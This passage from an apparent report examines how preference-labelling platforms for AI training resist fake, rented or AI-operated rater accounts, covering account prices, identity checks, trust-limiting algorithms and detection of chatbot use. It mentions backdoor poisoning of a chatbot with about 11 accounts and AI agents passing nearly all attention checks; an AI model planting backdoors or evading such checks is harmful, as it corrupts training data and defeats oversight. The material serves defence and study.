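| Payment details | Another bank or payment account | Couples with one account, people with none |
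| Device and location | Another device and internet address | Households, students in one building, travellers |
| Identity document and live selfie | Another person's document and face | People without accepted documents |
| One-per-person credential | Another person's credential | People who can't or won't go through the issuer's check |

A second email address is usually free, and a second phone number is cheap because people can rent one just long enough to receive a code. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, a price tracker launched in December 2025, put the average price at about $0.26 for an American number and nearly $5 for a Japanese one. At the American price, phone checks would add about $117 to the simulated attack on Arena that needed 450 accounts.

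Payment details help only where raters earn money. If thirty accounts send their earnings to one wallet, the platform has good reason to investigate, but someone with duplicate accounts can avoid this check by using a friend's wallet. Device and location signals require no effort from honest raters, since the platform collects them in the background. They are weak evidence on their own, because two sisters who share a laptop look much like one person with two accounts.

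An identity document with a live selfie is the first check on the list that normally requires a second person. On Outlier, where Scale AI's freelancers write prompts and rank chatbot answers, sellers asked $25 for one account and $70 for another, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*. At $70 each, 450 accounts would cost $31,500. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* lists similar prices for ready-made accounts on other services, with accounts on Amazon's cloud service advertised at $30, $45 and $70, and Google Ads accounts at £5 to €300. These are all asking prices, so they give only a rough idea of what buyers pay.

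The price matters less to someone who needs only a few accounts. In the experiments on poisoned training data, planting a backdoor in a chatbot took about 11 accounts, which would cost $770 at $70 each.

### Hidden locations on Mechanical Turk

In the summer of 2018, researchers running surveys on Mechanical Turk began to receive far more nonsense answers than usual. Most came from people abroad who were taking surveys meant for Americans and hiding their location by connecting through rented servers, though many researchers had suspected bots.

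A team of political scientists then checked the IP addresses of the 24,610 respondents to 37 surveys they had run since 2013. In the summer and autumn of 2018, about 20% of respondents had a foreign or disguised address. The share had already passed 15% in April 2015. The surveys admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 95%, but this requirement had not kept these people out.

Among respondents who hadn't disguised their foreign addresses, the largest group, about 18%, was in Venezuela. The Monkey Cage's *How the Venezuelan economic crisis is undermining social science research about everything* (2018) suggested that the country's economic collapse might be a cause, with inflation heading towards 1 million percent. It also pointed to an online thread about setting up accounts for other people to use.

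The political scientists tested what an address check would achieve in a survey of 576 people. Among the 471 with ordinary American addresses, 13 failed at least one of five quality checks, such as giving an age that matched their year of birth. Among the 96 with foreign or disguised addresses, 25 failed. Blocking those 96 would have removed 25 of the survey's 39 poor respondents, but also 71 people who passed every check. That may be a good trade in a survey of American opinion, where foreign answers are wrong however careful they are, but it is a worse one for a platform that collects people's preferences between poems.

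People with disguised addresses also spent an average of 135 seconds on four questions about American politics, compared with 30 seconds for ordinary respondents. They were probably looking up the answers, although they still scored slightly lower. Gold questions are likewise a weaker check on raters who can find the answers online.

In October 2018 the team tried blocking suspicious addresses at the start of a survey. The filter stopped 85 of the 406 people who tried to take it. None appealed, though one complained that they were an American who was travelling. The researchers took the lack of appeals as a sign that the filter had blocked few people by mistake. This is weak evidence, because appealing may take longer than finding another survey.

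Ahler, Roush and Sood ran three surveys on Mechanical Turk between 2018 and 2020 and judged 25–35% of the data to be of doubtful quality. The number of IP addresses that had completed a survey more than once or got around the location rule fell by almost half in that time, but suspicious addresses were still more common on Mechanical Turk than on other platforms.

In 2023, Douglas, Ewell and Brauer compared several sources of survey participants. Participants from Prolific and CloudResearch did better on attention checks than those from Mechanical Turk, and more of them had a unique IP address. Each high-quality respondent cost $1.90 on Prolific, $2.00 on CloudResearch and $4.36 on Mechanical Turk. CloudResearch recruited its participants from Mechanical Turk workers it had vetted, so much of its advantage probably came from testing people's work rather than checking their identities.

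### Verified accounts for sale and rent

Outlier pays people according to the country they live in, so an American or European account earns more than a Kenyan one for the same work. It asks workers for their name, address, phone number, identity document and tax details. But AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, found people on Facebook and WhatsApp trading accounts that had already passed these checks.

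Reporters posed as a Spanish resident and met a man with a Kenyan phone number who wanted to open an account in that person's name. He got as far as the request for a photo of an identity document, and the reporters stopped there, so the experiment doesn't show whether the document check would have caught him. He said he was preparing ten accounts a day for work, but sellers have a reason to exaggerate.

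The reporters also tried to buy an account. They paid the $70 asked, then another $30 for an extra they supposedly needed. The seller demanded a further $50 and never handed anything over. Dishonest sellers raise the real cost of an account:

expected cost = asking price / chance that the seller delivers

If one seller in four delivers, a $70 account costs a buyer $280 on average. Buyers can't complain to the platform, so they have trouble trusting sellers, and fraud among sellers gives platforms some protection.

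Renting avoids much of this risk, because the two sides split the money as it comes in. The reporters advertised for someone to work on an Outlier account for 40% of its earnings and heard from several Kenyans. One said that the Canadian owner of another account gave him 50%. AlgorithmWatch suggests that Kenyans were interested because Remotasks, Outlier's sister company, left the country in March 2024 after operating there on a large scale. Many experienced workers then lost a legitimate way to do the job.

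A Business Insider investigation, quoted in Briefly's *AI training is booming*, found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to AI training accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content. The main training companies ban resale, and Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every contributor and investigates suspicious accounts.

Some people who rent accounts are good at the work, and those who aren't lose the account. But Scale AI has had serious quality problems. *Scale AI’s Spam, Security Woes Plagued the Company While Serving Google* cites internal documents that describe "spammy behavior", including gibberish and AI-written text, by unqualified contractors on its work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. Rented accounts may have contributed, but so may careless people working under their own names.

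### Why a check at sign-up misses a rented account

An identity check at sign-up confirms that a real person with a real document opened the account. A rented account passes because the owner's passport is genuine and the owner's face matches it. The owner may also have no other account, but someone else then does the work. LinkedIn has the same problem. Indicator's *ID-Verified Hot Chicks* describes companies that rent people's verified profiles and use them to send sales messages in bulk.

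The careless rater in the earlier example earns $17 by skimming 85 tasks before being removed. If they rent the account, they pay nothing in advance and keep 40% of that, or $6.80 for about 28 minutes of work. This is about $14 an hour, compared with $6 for honest work.

The owner has more to lose, because if the platform accepts each identity only once, removal permanently ends the owner's income from the account. A sensible owner therefore avoids careless workers. Each removal also leaves one fewer willing owner. One man told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts as fraudulent. He was looking for new ones and had a team of idle workers, which suggests that the blocks did his business some harm.

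Repeated checks make renting out an account harder, because the owner has to stay available. Suppose a platform asks for a selfie at random, once every 200 tasks on average, and the owner can get to a camera in time for half of the checks. The account then has a 25% chance of passing two checks and a 3% chance of passing five. Five checks take about 1,000 tasks on average, so few rented accounts would last much longer than that.

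These checks mostly catch people who do the work well enough to keep an account for a long time. The careless rater who lasts 85 tasks would have only about a one-in-three chance of getting a selfie request before the gold questions led to removal. An account owner who lives with the person doing the work can also pass every check. AlgorithmWatch notes that in online gig work, several members of a family may share one account.

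Honest raters fail face checks too, because of poor light, a cheap camera or a changed appearance. If each check wrongly rejects 1% of them and the platform checks once a week, about 41% of honest raters will fail at least once a year. Allowing a second attempt would cut this to about 0.5% if the two failures are unrelated, but someone whose camera is always bad will probably fail both.

### The complaints about Outlier's checks

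Repeated checks also require a platform to collect a lot of information about its workers. On October 27, 2026, the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed five complaints about this against Scale AI under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. It filed two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands (noyb, *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, 2026). Rijo explains in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (2026) that no single national regulator takes the lead because Scale AI has no main office in the EU.

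The complaints make three main allegations:

- **Tracking:** Outlier lets outside companies track people while they work. The French complaint alleges that one tool, Fullstory, logged keyboard input and cursor movements, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). Filings seen by Reuters refer to as many as 19 trackers.
- **Identity checks:** workers have to send identity documents and video of their face to a verification company called Persona. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the complaints call these checks invasive and say that Outlier repeated them without explanation.
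- **Unanswered requests:** four workers asked for a copy of their data and, noyb says, got no reply.

The next day, Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" in a statement to Reuters that EconoTimes quotes. The company said that it discloses its practices and requires workers' consent, and that its tools verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential projects and ensure correct payment. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

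Scale AI describes some of the practices in its own policies, so they are not in dispute. According to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026), the company may keep verification data for up to two years after a worker's last contact. On some projects, a separate tool captures the worker's screen about once a minute. An automated detection can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single capture.

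Workers can refuse the screen captures, but then they can't do paid sessions on those projects. In its notice for this tool, Scale AI relies on its "legitimate interests" rather than consent as the legal basis. That basis requires weighing the company's needs against workers' rights, and it fits poorly with a public defence based on consent.

Some of these practices could do more than others against rented accounts. A repeated face check directly tests whether the owner is present. Screen captures might reveal an unauthorized chatbot or a shared login. Sending details of a worker's activity to TikTok or LinkedIn probably wouldn't help detect either, so a platform could drop advertising trackers without weakening its defences.

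### Proving uniqueness without revealing identity

Researchers have proposed several ways to issue pseudonyms similar to the unreplaceable ones in Friedman and Resnick's model, which limit each person to one account without revealing who they are.

In 2008, Bryan Ford and Jacob Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties", where people gather in person at many places at the same time and each receive one digital pseudonym. Nobody has to show a document, because a person can't be in two places at once. The scheme excludes people who are ill, at work or far away at the appointed time. The organizers also have to hold new events regularly to admit newcomers and renew old pseudonyms. The scheme has remained mostly a research idea.

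*Personhood credentials*, a 2024 paper by Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, describes a broader class of systems with two requirements. The issuer gives each person at most one credential, and nobody can link a person's activity across services, even if the services and the issuer work together. An issuer could check uniqueness with government documents, biometrics or a meeting in person.

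One way to meet both requirements is to store a secret on the person's phone and calculate a different code for each platform:

code = f(secret, platform name)

Here f is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The phone also sends a cryptographic proof that the code comes from a valid credential, without revealing which one. If a platform removes Ana and she tries to open a new account, her phone produces the same code and the platform can refuse her. On another platform her code is different, and the two companies can't tell that both codes belong to her.

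Each person can get only one credential per issuer. A platform that accepts credentials from five issuers could therefore have five accounts from one person, so 450 accounts would take at least 90 people. Accepting only one issuer prevents this, but it lets that issuer exclude anyone and shuts out people who can't pass its check. The 2024 paper is a proposal that favors having several issuers.

World ID is the best-known large-scale attempt to build such a system. Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, developed it and launched it publicly in 2023. A device called the Orb photographs a person's irises, turns the pattern into a code and compares that code with those of everyone already signed up. If there is no match, the person receives a credential on their phone.

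This comparison has to be extremely accurate because it involves so many people:

chance of a false match ≈ people already enrolled × error rate per comparison

If a system compares each newcomer with 10 million enrolled people and makes one false match per billion comparisons, it will wrongly flag about 1% of honest newcomers as already enrolled. At one false match per million, it will flag nearly all of them. Checking a selfie against a passport is much easier because it compares only two faces.

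Regulators and courts have restricted World ID in several countries. Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop scanning in March 2024. Brazil's data protection authority banned paying people to be scanned in January 2025, and Kenya's High Court ordered the deletion of biometric data collected there in May 2025. The company opened its first American sites that same month. People who live far from an Orb, or in a country that has stopped the scans, can't get a World ID credential, and others don't want to give a company an image of their eyes.

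People can also sell or rent out their credentials. In 2023, the news site CoinDesk reported a black market in China for World ID accounts that people in other countries had verified. A person with no interest in rating loses little by renting out a credential, like the owner of an unused Outlier account. World ID later added an optional repeated check that compares the user's face with an image taken at the Orb. If many services used the same credential, owners might be less willing to rent it out, because they would risk losing access to services they wanted for themselves.

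### Unique raters who don't read

A perfect identity check would show only that each account belongs to a different person who is present. That person could still click at random, vote for a friend's company or let a model answer.

The Mechanical Turk researchers ran another survey in September 2018 with two attention checks that told people which answer to choose. Only 58.7% of respondents with ordinary American addresses passed both, compared with 31.1% of those with disguised addresses and 41.0% of those with openly foreign ones. Removing everyone with a suspicious address would have raised the overall pass rate, but about two in five of the remaining respondents would still have failed at least one check.

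Gold questions and repeated pairs are still necessary after an identity check, because the check doesn't make raters more accurate. It does make it harder for raters to return after they are removed for failing gold questions, unless they rent someone else's account.

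## Can a platform limit the influence of accounts it cannot verify?

A platform can let anyone rate, including people whose identity it can't check, and limit how much all the unverified accounts together can change a result. Giving each newcomer a small fixed weight doesn't achieve this, because their combined influence still grows with every new account. The limit has to apply to the whole group, so that each extra fake account takes its influence from the other unverified accounts.

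Tournesol, a website run by a Swiss association, has worked this way since September 2023. Visitors choose two YouTube videos and mark on a scale from −10 to 10 which one they would recommend more widely. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes the software that turns these comparisons into a public score for each video.

### Trust from email addresses and vouches

Tournesol treats some email domains as evidence that an account belongs to a separate person. Someone with an address at who.int, the World Health Organization's domain, gets a trust score of 1. An address at proton.me adds no trust, because anyone can open several there.

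People without an accepted address can gain trust if other users vouch for them. If a user with trust t has vouched for k people, each of those people receives

trust per vouch = 0.8 × t / (5 + k)

The 5 acts like five imaginary people who always take a share, so vouching for a second person reduces the first person's share by only a seventh. Without the 5, that share would halve, and users would hesitate to vouch for more people. The table shows what a fully trusted user passes on.

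| People vouched for | Trust each receives | Total passed on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.133 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.080 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.053 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.0076 | 0.76 |

The total trust a user passes on stays below 0.8, however many people they vouch for. Vouches from different users add up, to a maximum score of 1, so a newcomer reaches full trust if eight fully trusted people each vouch only for them. Trust falls quickly along a chain of vouches. If Ana has a trust of 1 and vouches only for Ben, Ben gets 0.133. If Ben then vouches only for Cal, Cal gets 0.018.

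### What an attacker can gain from vouching

An attacker with some trust can open fake accounts, vouch for them and have them vouch for one another. The attacker's own vouches pass on at most 80% of their trust, the fake accounts pass on at most 80% of that, and so on. These amounts add up to at most four times the attacker's trust, because 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … approaches 4. Hoang and colleagues prove that, for any pattern of vouches, one user's vouches can change the sum of all users' trust scores by at most four times the trust that user would have if they vouched for no one.

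By the same formulas, a fully trusted attacker with 100 fake accounts that all vouch for one another gains about 3.2 units of extra trust. The gain is 3.9 with 1,000 accounts and still below 4 with a million.

The max-flow score described earlier has such a limit only if fake accounts have to share the trust that reaches them. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) applies this kind of sharing to payments between AI agents. Each payment reserves part of the trust along its route until the buyer reports how the deal went, so another payment can't rely on the same trust in the meantime. If honest agents have extended 20 units of trust to an attacker's accounts, they can have at most 20 units of money at risk with those accounts. That limit held in tests with up to 10,000 fake identities.

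A rule that gave extra accounts no benefit at all would also give honest people's ratings no weight. *Iolaus* (Molavi Kakhki, Kliman-Silver and Mislove, 2013) explains why, using a social network in which connections take effort to make. Suppose Ana and Ben are both connected to a trusted user, and Cal is connected to Ana and Ben. Cal could be a real person, Ana's second account or Ben's second account, and the network would look the same in all three cases. To ensure that a second account never adds weight, the rule has to give Cal a weight of zero. Nearly everyone in a real network is in Cal's position, so *Iolaus*, too, only limits the total weight one person can gain.

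How well Solidago's limit works depends on the list of accepted email domains. Someone who can create 100 addresses at an accepted domain starts with a total trust of 100 and can raise it to nearly 500 by vouching.

### A shared allowance for everyone else

Many honest users have no accepted address and know nobody on the site, which leaves them with a trust score of zero. Tournesol's users asked for these people to have some say. Solidago therefore raises everyone's vote on a video to a common minimum, but limits how much weight this can add:

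added weight ≤ 2 + 0.1 × trusted weight

The trusted weight is the sum of the trust scores of everyone who has rated the video. Suppose 30 fully trusted users have rated it, so the allowance is 5. If five users with a trust score of zero also rate it, each gets a full vote. If 100 do, each gets 0.05 of a vote, and if 100,000 do, each gets 0.00005. The table shows the maximum combined share of the vote for users with a trust score of zero.

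| Fully trusted raters | Allowance | Largest share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 100% |
| 1 | 2.1 | 68% |
| 10 | 3 | 23% |
| 30 | 5 | 14% |
| 100 | 12 | 11% |

Unverified accounts can therefore outvote trusted ones until at least three fully trusted people have rated a video. Lowering a score takes a smaller share of the voting weight. To favor videos that few people dislike, Tournesol aims for a score that raters with about 80% of the weight would match or exceed. Fake accounts with 20% of the weight can then pull a score down, and the allowance gives them that share on any video with up to 13 fully trusted raters.

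Each unit of voting weight can move a video's public score, which runs from −100 to 100, by at most 10 points, so a video that only unverified accounts have rated can't score above 20. This limit also keeps the scores of good videos low until enough people have rated them.

The allowance often gives an attacker more influence than a vouch does. One vouch from a fully trusted user gives an attacker 0.133 units of trust, which fake accounts can multiply to at most 0.67. On the video with 30 trusted raters, the same fake accounts could use an allowance of 5 without anyone vouching for them. They would also get a separate allowance on every other video, because the rule has no sitewide limit.

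### Results so far, and who has little say

Hoang and colleagues tested Solidago on simulated users, some of whom rated videos opposite to the honest majority view. With strict limits on each vote, the final scores stayed positively correlated with the true ones. They write that this held even "given a majority of trustworthy users", presumably meaning "untrustworthy", since the result would otherwise be unremarkable. When most users were honest, looser limits gave more accurate scores.

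The simulation favored the trust system by assuming that everyone with an accepted email address was honest and that hostile users vouched only for one another. Hostile users would then have had no trust, so the test provides little evidence about an attacker who persuades one honest person to vouch for them.

By September 2024, more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons of about 35,000 videos. Each video appeared in about 11 comparisons on average, so many probably had few trusted raters. Unverified accounts have the largest share on such videos. The paper reports that several active users welcomed the new system, but it describes no attack on the live site. The deployment shows that the method is practical, while the evidence that it resists fake accounts comes from the proofs and the simulation.

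The limit mostly hurts honest people without an accepted address. Suppose 100 of them share the allowance of 5 on the video that has 30 trusted raters, and an attacker adds 1,000 fake accounts. The total stays at 5, but the honest group's share falls from 5 to about 0.45, and the attacker gets the rest. People who rate privately, for instance because a video criticizes their employer, also get only half a vote, since outsiders can't check private ratings.

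### Influence that raters earn by being right early

A platform can give raters influence for improving its predictions, instead of checking who they are. In 2007, Resnick and Sami published a method for doing this, called the influence limiter, for sites that recommend articles or films. Their paper *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* summarizes how the method works and what it can't do.

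The site first predicts how much a reader will like an item, and each new rating moves that prediction. Once the reader rates the item, the site can calculate whether each move made the prediction better or worse. Raters earn credit for improving it. On the next item, the site limits how far a rater can move the prediction, so that the damage can't exceed their credit if they turn out to be wrong.

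Suppose each newcomer starts with a credit of 0.01 and the site measures error as the squared gap between prediction and outcome. If the site gives an article a 50% chance of pleasing the reader, the newcomer can raise that to about 51%. If the reader likes the article, the newcomer's credit nearly doubles. On similar articles, they could then raise the prediction to 52%, 54%, 57% and 62%, as long as they keep being right. Someone who agrees only once the prediction has reached 95% gains almost no credit, because little error is left to remove.

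The starting credit comes from the guarantee the site wants:

starting credit = c / n

An attacker with n fake accounts can then cause at most c units of damage across all items. To limit the damage from 1,000 accounts to 10 units, the platform gives each account a starting value of 0.01. This limit holds whatever share of raters is honest, and raters gain the most influence by rating honestly.

The drawback is that the site mostly ignores an honest newcomer's first ratings. To prepare for a million fake accounts instead of a thousand, it has to cut the starting credit by a factor of 1,000. Because credit roughly doubles with each correct rating, an honest rater in the example then needs about ten more correct ratings to reach the same credit. In general, the amount of useful information the site discards from each honest rater grows with the logarithm of n/c.

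Resnick and Sami also prove that no method can do fundamentally better, because a well-informed rater and a lucky guesser look alike until they have rated many items. If the number of fake accounts is unlimited, a site can cap the damage only by discarding everything honest raters tell it.

The guarantee covers only net damage, so a rater can build up credit on a hundred items they don't care about and use it on one they do. The guarantee also counts only the immediate change in a prediction, not the effect a false rating may have on later predictions. Resnick and Sami list this second problem as future work.

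### Counting only the votes that were needed

*DSybil* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2009) also makes raters earn influence, but its design allows damage to grow slowly with the number of fake accounts. It is designed for recommending items that are either good or bad, such as news stories on the site Digg. It keeps a separate set of trust scores for each reader, and all accounts start at zero.

1. If the accounts that voted for a story have a combined trust of at least 1, DSybil recommends it. If no story reaches that level, it picks one at random.
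2. If the reader dislikes the story, DSybil halves the trust of everyone who voted for it.
3. If the reader likes a story that DSybil picked at random, the voters with no trust share 0.5 units equally, and then all of its voters' trust doubles.
4. If the reader likes a story that already had enough trusted votes, nobody's trust changes.

The last rule stops fake accounts from gaining trust by voting for stories already sure to succeed. Yu and colleagues also reject an ordinary trial period for newcomers, such as requiring ten correct votes before an account counts, because a fake account could pass it without helping the reader.

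Fake accounts can still dilute the starting trust. If ten accounts voted for the random story, each ends up with 0.1. If a million did, each ends up with 0.000001, and an honest voter needs about 20 more doublings before their vote is enough by itself. Multiplying the fake accounts by 1,000 adds only about ten doublings, which is why the harm grows so slowly:

expected bad recommendations ≤ (1 + 2p) / (p × f) × D × log₂(4V)

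Here p is the share of stories that are good, V is the largest number of votes on any story, and D is the number of like-minded voters needed to cover a share f of the good stories. With p = 0.5, f = 0.6 and D = 5, the limit is about 530 bad recommendations if stories get up to 10,000 votes, and 1,200 if they get up to 10 billion. Multiplying the maximum number of votes by a million thus multiplies the limit by only 2.25. Yu and colleagues prove that no other algorithm can reduce this growth with D and V by more than a constant factor.

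DSybil's developers tested its assumptions on a year of Digg data, with 496,622 users and about 45 million votes. Even if only one user in 100 shared a reader's taste, fewer than five of those users were enough to cover 60% of the stories, because a few people voted on a huge number of stories. If everyone had voted equally often, it would have taken about 240. With 10 billion fake voters on each story and about 1,200 honest ones, the developers calculated that 12% of recommendations would be bad, or 4% if the reader had been using DSybil for a month before the attack. They had built the software but not yet tried it on a live site.

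This doesn't contradict Resnick and Sami's proof, which requires a fixed cap on damage. DSybil's limit rises with the number of fake accounts. DSybil also assumes that each reader has a few very active voters with similar taste, and it needs some limit on the number of votes per story. Yu and colleagues suggest a weekly computing puzzle for each account, which would force an attacker to control about a million computers to cast 10 billion votes on one story.

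DSybil also discards honest information. It ignores all votes when no story has enough trusted support, and people who vote only for popular good stories may never gain any trust. Attackers can make this worse by adding their own trusted votes to a good story so that honest voters gain no trust from it. The method also needs feedback from readers over a long period, but Molavi Kakhki and colleagues found that only 15% of users in data from the review site Yelp had written more than five reviews.

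### Making people answer for those they vouch for

In Solidago, a user loses nothing if someone they vouched for turns out to be a fake account. Two designs from 2026 add a penalty.

Wu and Konstantinidis (2026), in *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation*, give newcomers a starting reputation proportional to their endorsers' reputation. If a newcomer behaves badly, their endorser loses reputation, and whoever endorsed that endorser loses a smaller amount. Good behavior brings rewards along the same chain. In tests on real datasets, the system did better than five others on four measures.

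The researchers also say that keeping the records of people who leave stops them from returning under a new identity to escape their past, but this works only if the system recognizes the newcomer as the same person. Even if it doesn't, a returning cheat would have to find a new endorser willing to take the risk.

A design from November 2026 combines vouching with probation. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, specifies a network called MagMell, where researchers publish papers and assess one another's work. Anyone can join and read, but an account needs one of the following before it can build a reputation:

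- an existing member or an institution vouches for it
- its owner shows a credential proving that they are a unique person
- its work earns recognition from at least two research communities over 26 weeks

A member who vouches for someone stakes some of their reputation for a year. They lose that stake if the network penalizes the newcomer for using fake accounts or colluding during that time. Each member can vouch for at most five people a year. New accounts spend 26 weeks on probation, during which they can't vouch for others and can risk only a small amount of reputation on their assessments. Prost rejects entry fees because they exclude researchers with little money.

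The quota alone would not stop a patient attacker. If each account vouched for five more as soon as its probation ended, one member could add five accounts immediately, 25 after six months and 125 after a year. The reputation each account has to put at stake limits this growth, but Prost leaves that amount to later calibration.

MagMell aims to make a fresh account worth less than a damaged one, so that nobody gains by starting over. Its ranking formula doesn't achieve this alone. In simulations, a new account ranked at about the 27th percentile, and 23% of honest accounts would have ranked higher if their owners had replaced them with new ones. Vouching stakes and probation have to remove the remaining incentive to start over, and Prost says their effect still needs to be evaluated.

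The simulations do support ranking each account by the weakest of several signals, as MagMell does. These signals include how much recognition the account's work gets and how trusted the people behind that recognition are. When an attacker added 20 endorsements from fake accounts to an average researcher's record, the researcher fell by about 50 percentile points, because the endorsers were so little trusted. When the signals were simply averaged instead, a newcomer with 400 fake endorsements rose by 42 percentile points.

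Using the weakest signal made the ranking of honest researchers less accurate, lowering its correlation with true quality from 0.62 to 0.51. With this signal, the system also sent 9.5% of people with unusual but legitimate habits for a human check, compared with 3.5% of other honest researchers.

A large enough group of cheats can also make its behavior look normal. In one simulation, 5% of authors always endorsed one another, while the checks flagged only the most extreme 2% of accounts. The group ended up 34 points above honest authors of the same quality. When Prost added a fixed threshold for returning favors, the group fell to 27 points below them.

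MagMell also lets members stake reputation on their judgement of a paper and settles the bet later, according to how much independent recognition the paper receives. This worked poorly for criticism. By the time the bets were due, papers that honest members had criticized averaged 1.4 independent reads, compared with 79 for papers they had endorsed, so about 98% of the criticisms ended without a result. These results come from invented data, and nobody has built the network.

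### What would work for paid preference labelling

A shared allowance is the easiest of these ideas to transfer, since raters don't have to know one another. The platform needs a group it trusts on other grounds, such as people who have passed an identity check and enough gold questions. If most pairs get only one label, the platform can apply the allowance to each topic instead of each pair. A single allowance for the whole dataset would let an attacker use all of it on one topic.

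The allowance would have to be much smaller than Tournesol's, which is about 9% of the total weight on the most popular videos, because attackers in the poisoning experiments described earlier needed between 0.3% and 5% of the labels.

A very low limit on the total weight of unverified raters makes their labels expensive. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 labels come from unverified raters and the platform limits them to 0.5% of the total weight. Each label then counts as 0.05 of a normal one, so at $0.20 per label the platform pays $4 for the equivalent of one normal label. It can recover most of the lost value by storing the labels and raising their weight once the rater has passed more tests. Feedback buttons and open voting sites don't pay for votes, so low weights cost them less.

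Vouching fits paid labelling poorly. Most raters on a marketplace work alone, and the trade in Outlier accounts suggests that some would sell their vouches. A seller who doesn't care about the platform would accept any price above

stake × chance of losing it

If a rater stakes $50 on a fake account and the platform has a 50% chance of catching it in time, the rater's expected loss is $25. Honest raters would have little reason to vouch, because if the platform wrongly removes 5% of good newcomers, each honest vouch costs $2.50 on average and earns nothing. A reward for vouching would fix that, but it would also encourage people to vouch for strangers. Vouching is more likely to work in a managed firm, where team leaders know the people they supervise and could lose their jobs.

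Probation is already common on labelling platforms, but rewarding only the votes that were needed is harder to adopt. DSybil and the influence limiter both depend on a reader's later verdict, which a platform that buys one label per pair doesn't have. Gold questions could replace that verdict, but a correct answer to an obvious question removes little uncertainty, so it would earn little influence under the influence limiter. Raters could earn the most on close pairs, where even experts disagree about which answer is better.

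DSybil handles differences in taste by giving each reader their own trusted voters. A reward model that serves everyone has no single reader to learn from. If the company's staff take that role, only raters who share their taste gain influence. Solidago avoids this problem because its trust scores depend on whether someone is likely to be a separate person, not on whether they are right. But a labelling platform that copied it would give the most weight to people with an accepted email address and the people they know, and this group's preferences may differ from everyone else's.

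## What changes when models do the rating or help with it?

A real person with a verified identity can still secretly pass rating tasks to a chatbot and submit the labels it chooses. Platforms also use language models openly as raters, and some have models check or assist human raters. The main problem with secret use is detecting it, while with open use it is working out how much independent evidence the labels provide.

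### Raters who secretly use a model

In September 2026, contractors who help improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI (Cox, 2026, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*). Cox's earlier article, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026), reports that some of OpenAI's contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, summarize what the user wanted, then rate and critique several possible answers.

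One contractor showed Cox what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Another said that AI use was the quickest way to get removed and that many people had lost work over it, but nobody gave a total. Mercor, which hired two of the contractors, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI on a task.

Other contractors check raters' work for signs of chatbot use, such as repetitive wording, punctuation typical of chatbots and very fast work. Under their instructions, they may not use AI-detection software, which is considered unreliable, or explain their suspicions to the rater, who could then hide the signs. These reviewers have written critiques to examine, but a preference label is a single click, which looks the same whether or not the rater followed a chatbot's advice.

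A different contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the training. A ban on AI tools would not prevent either behavior.

In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) report an early measurement of secret AI use. They paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers $1 for each summary of a medical abstract, and trained a program to tell human summaries from ChatGPT's. The program attributed 15 to 21 of the 46 summaries (33–46%) to a model, depending on the confidence threshold. It classed all five summaries that contained no pasted text as human, which suggests that it rarely mistook human work for a model's. The figure is more than three years old, and it may be too high for preference labels because summarizing is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot.

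### Agents that pass the checks

AI agents can now complete whole surveys without a person. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) tested one that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. Researchers designed these checks to catch people who don't read the instructions, but models read instructions well.

Gold questions have the same weakness because they measure accuracy, not who did the work. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models on 1,000 preference pairs with known answers, and the best model was right 95.5% of the time. Eight correct answers in a row are enough to pass the sequential test without a mistake. A rater who copied that model would manage this 69% of the time, compared with 43% for a careful person who is right 90% of the time.

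When a rater consults a chatbot on a pair with a clear answer, the developer may lose little beyond the money it could have saved by asking the model directly. The choice between the goldfish poems is a matter of taste, so the developer ends up with the chatbot's preference instead of the human one it paid for. If many raters consult the same chatbot, its preferences can look like a broad human consensus. Gold questions won't reveal this, because they avoid matters of taste.

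An account price of $17 was enough to deter the careless rater, but it may not deter someone who copies an accurate model's answers, because they may never fail the gold questions. At $0.20 per task, they earn $200 from one account after 1,000 tasks, and they can run other accounts without reading anything.

AI agents are much more common on some platforms than on others. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave 12 detection tests to people tested in person, AI agents and participants from seven online sources. They kept the five that best separated people from agents. The table shows how many participants failed at least one of those five.

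| Source | Participants | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics Panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

Some of those who failed were probably people who looked up answers or pasted text. The gap between Prolific and the in-person group is also small enough to be due to chance.

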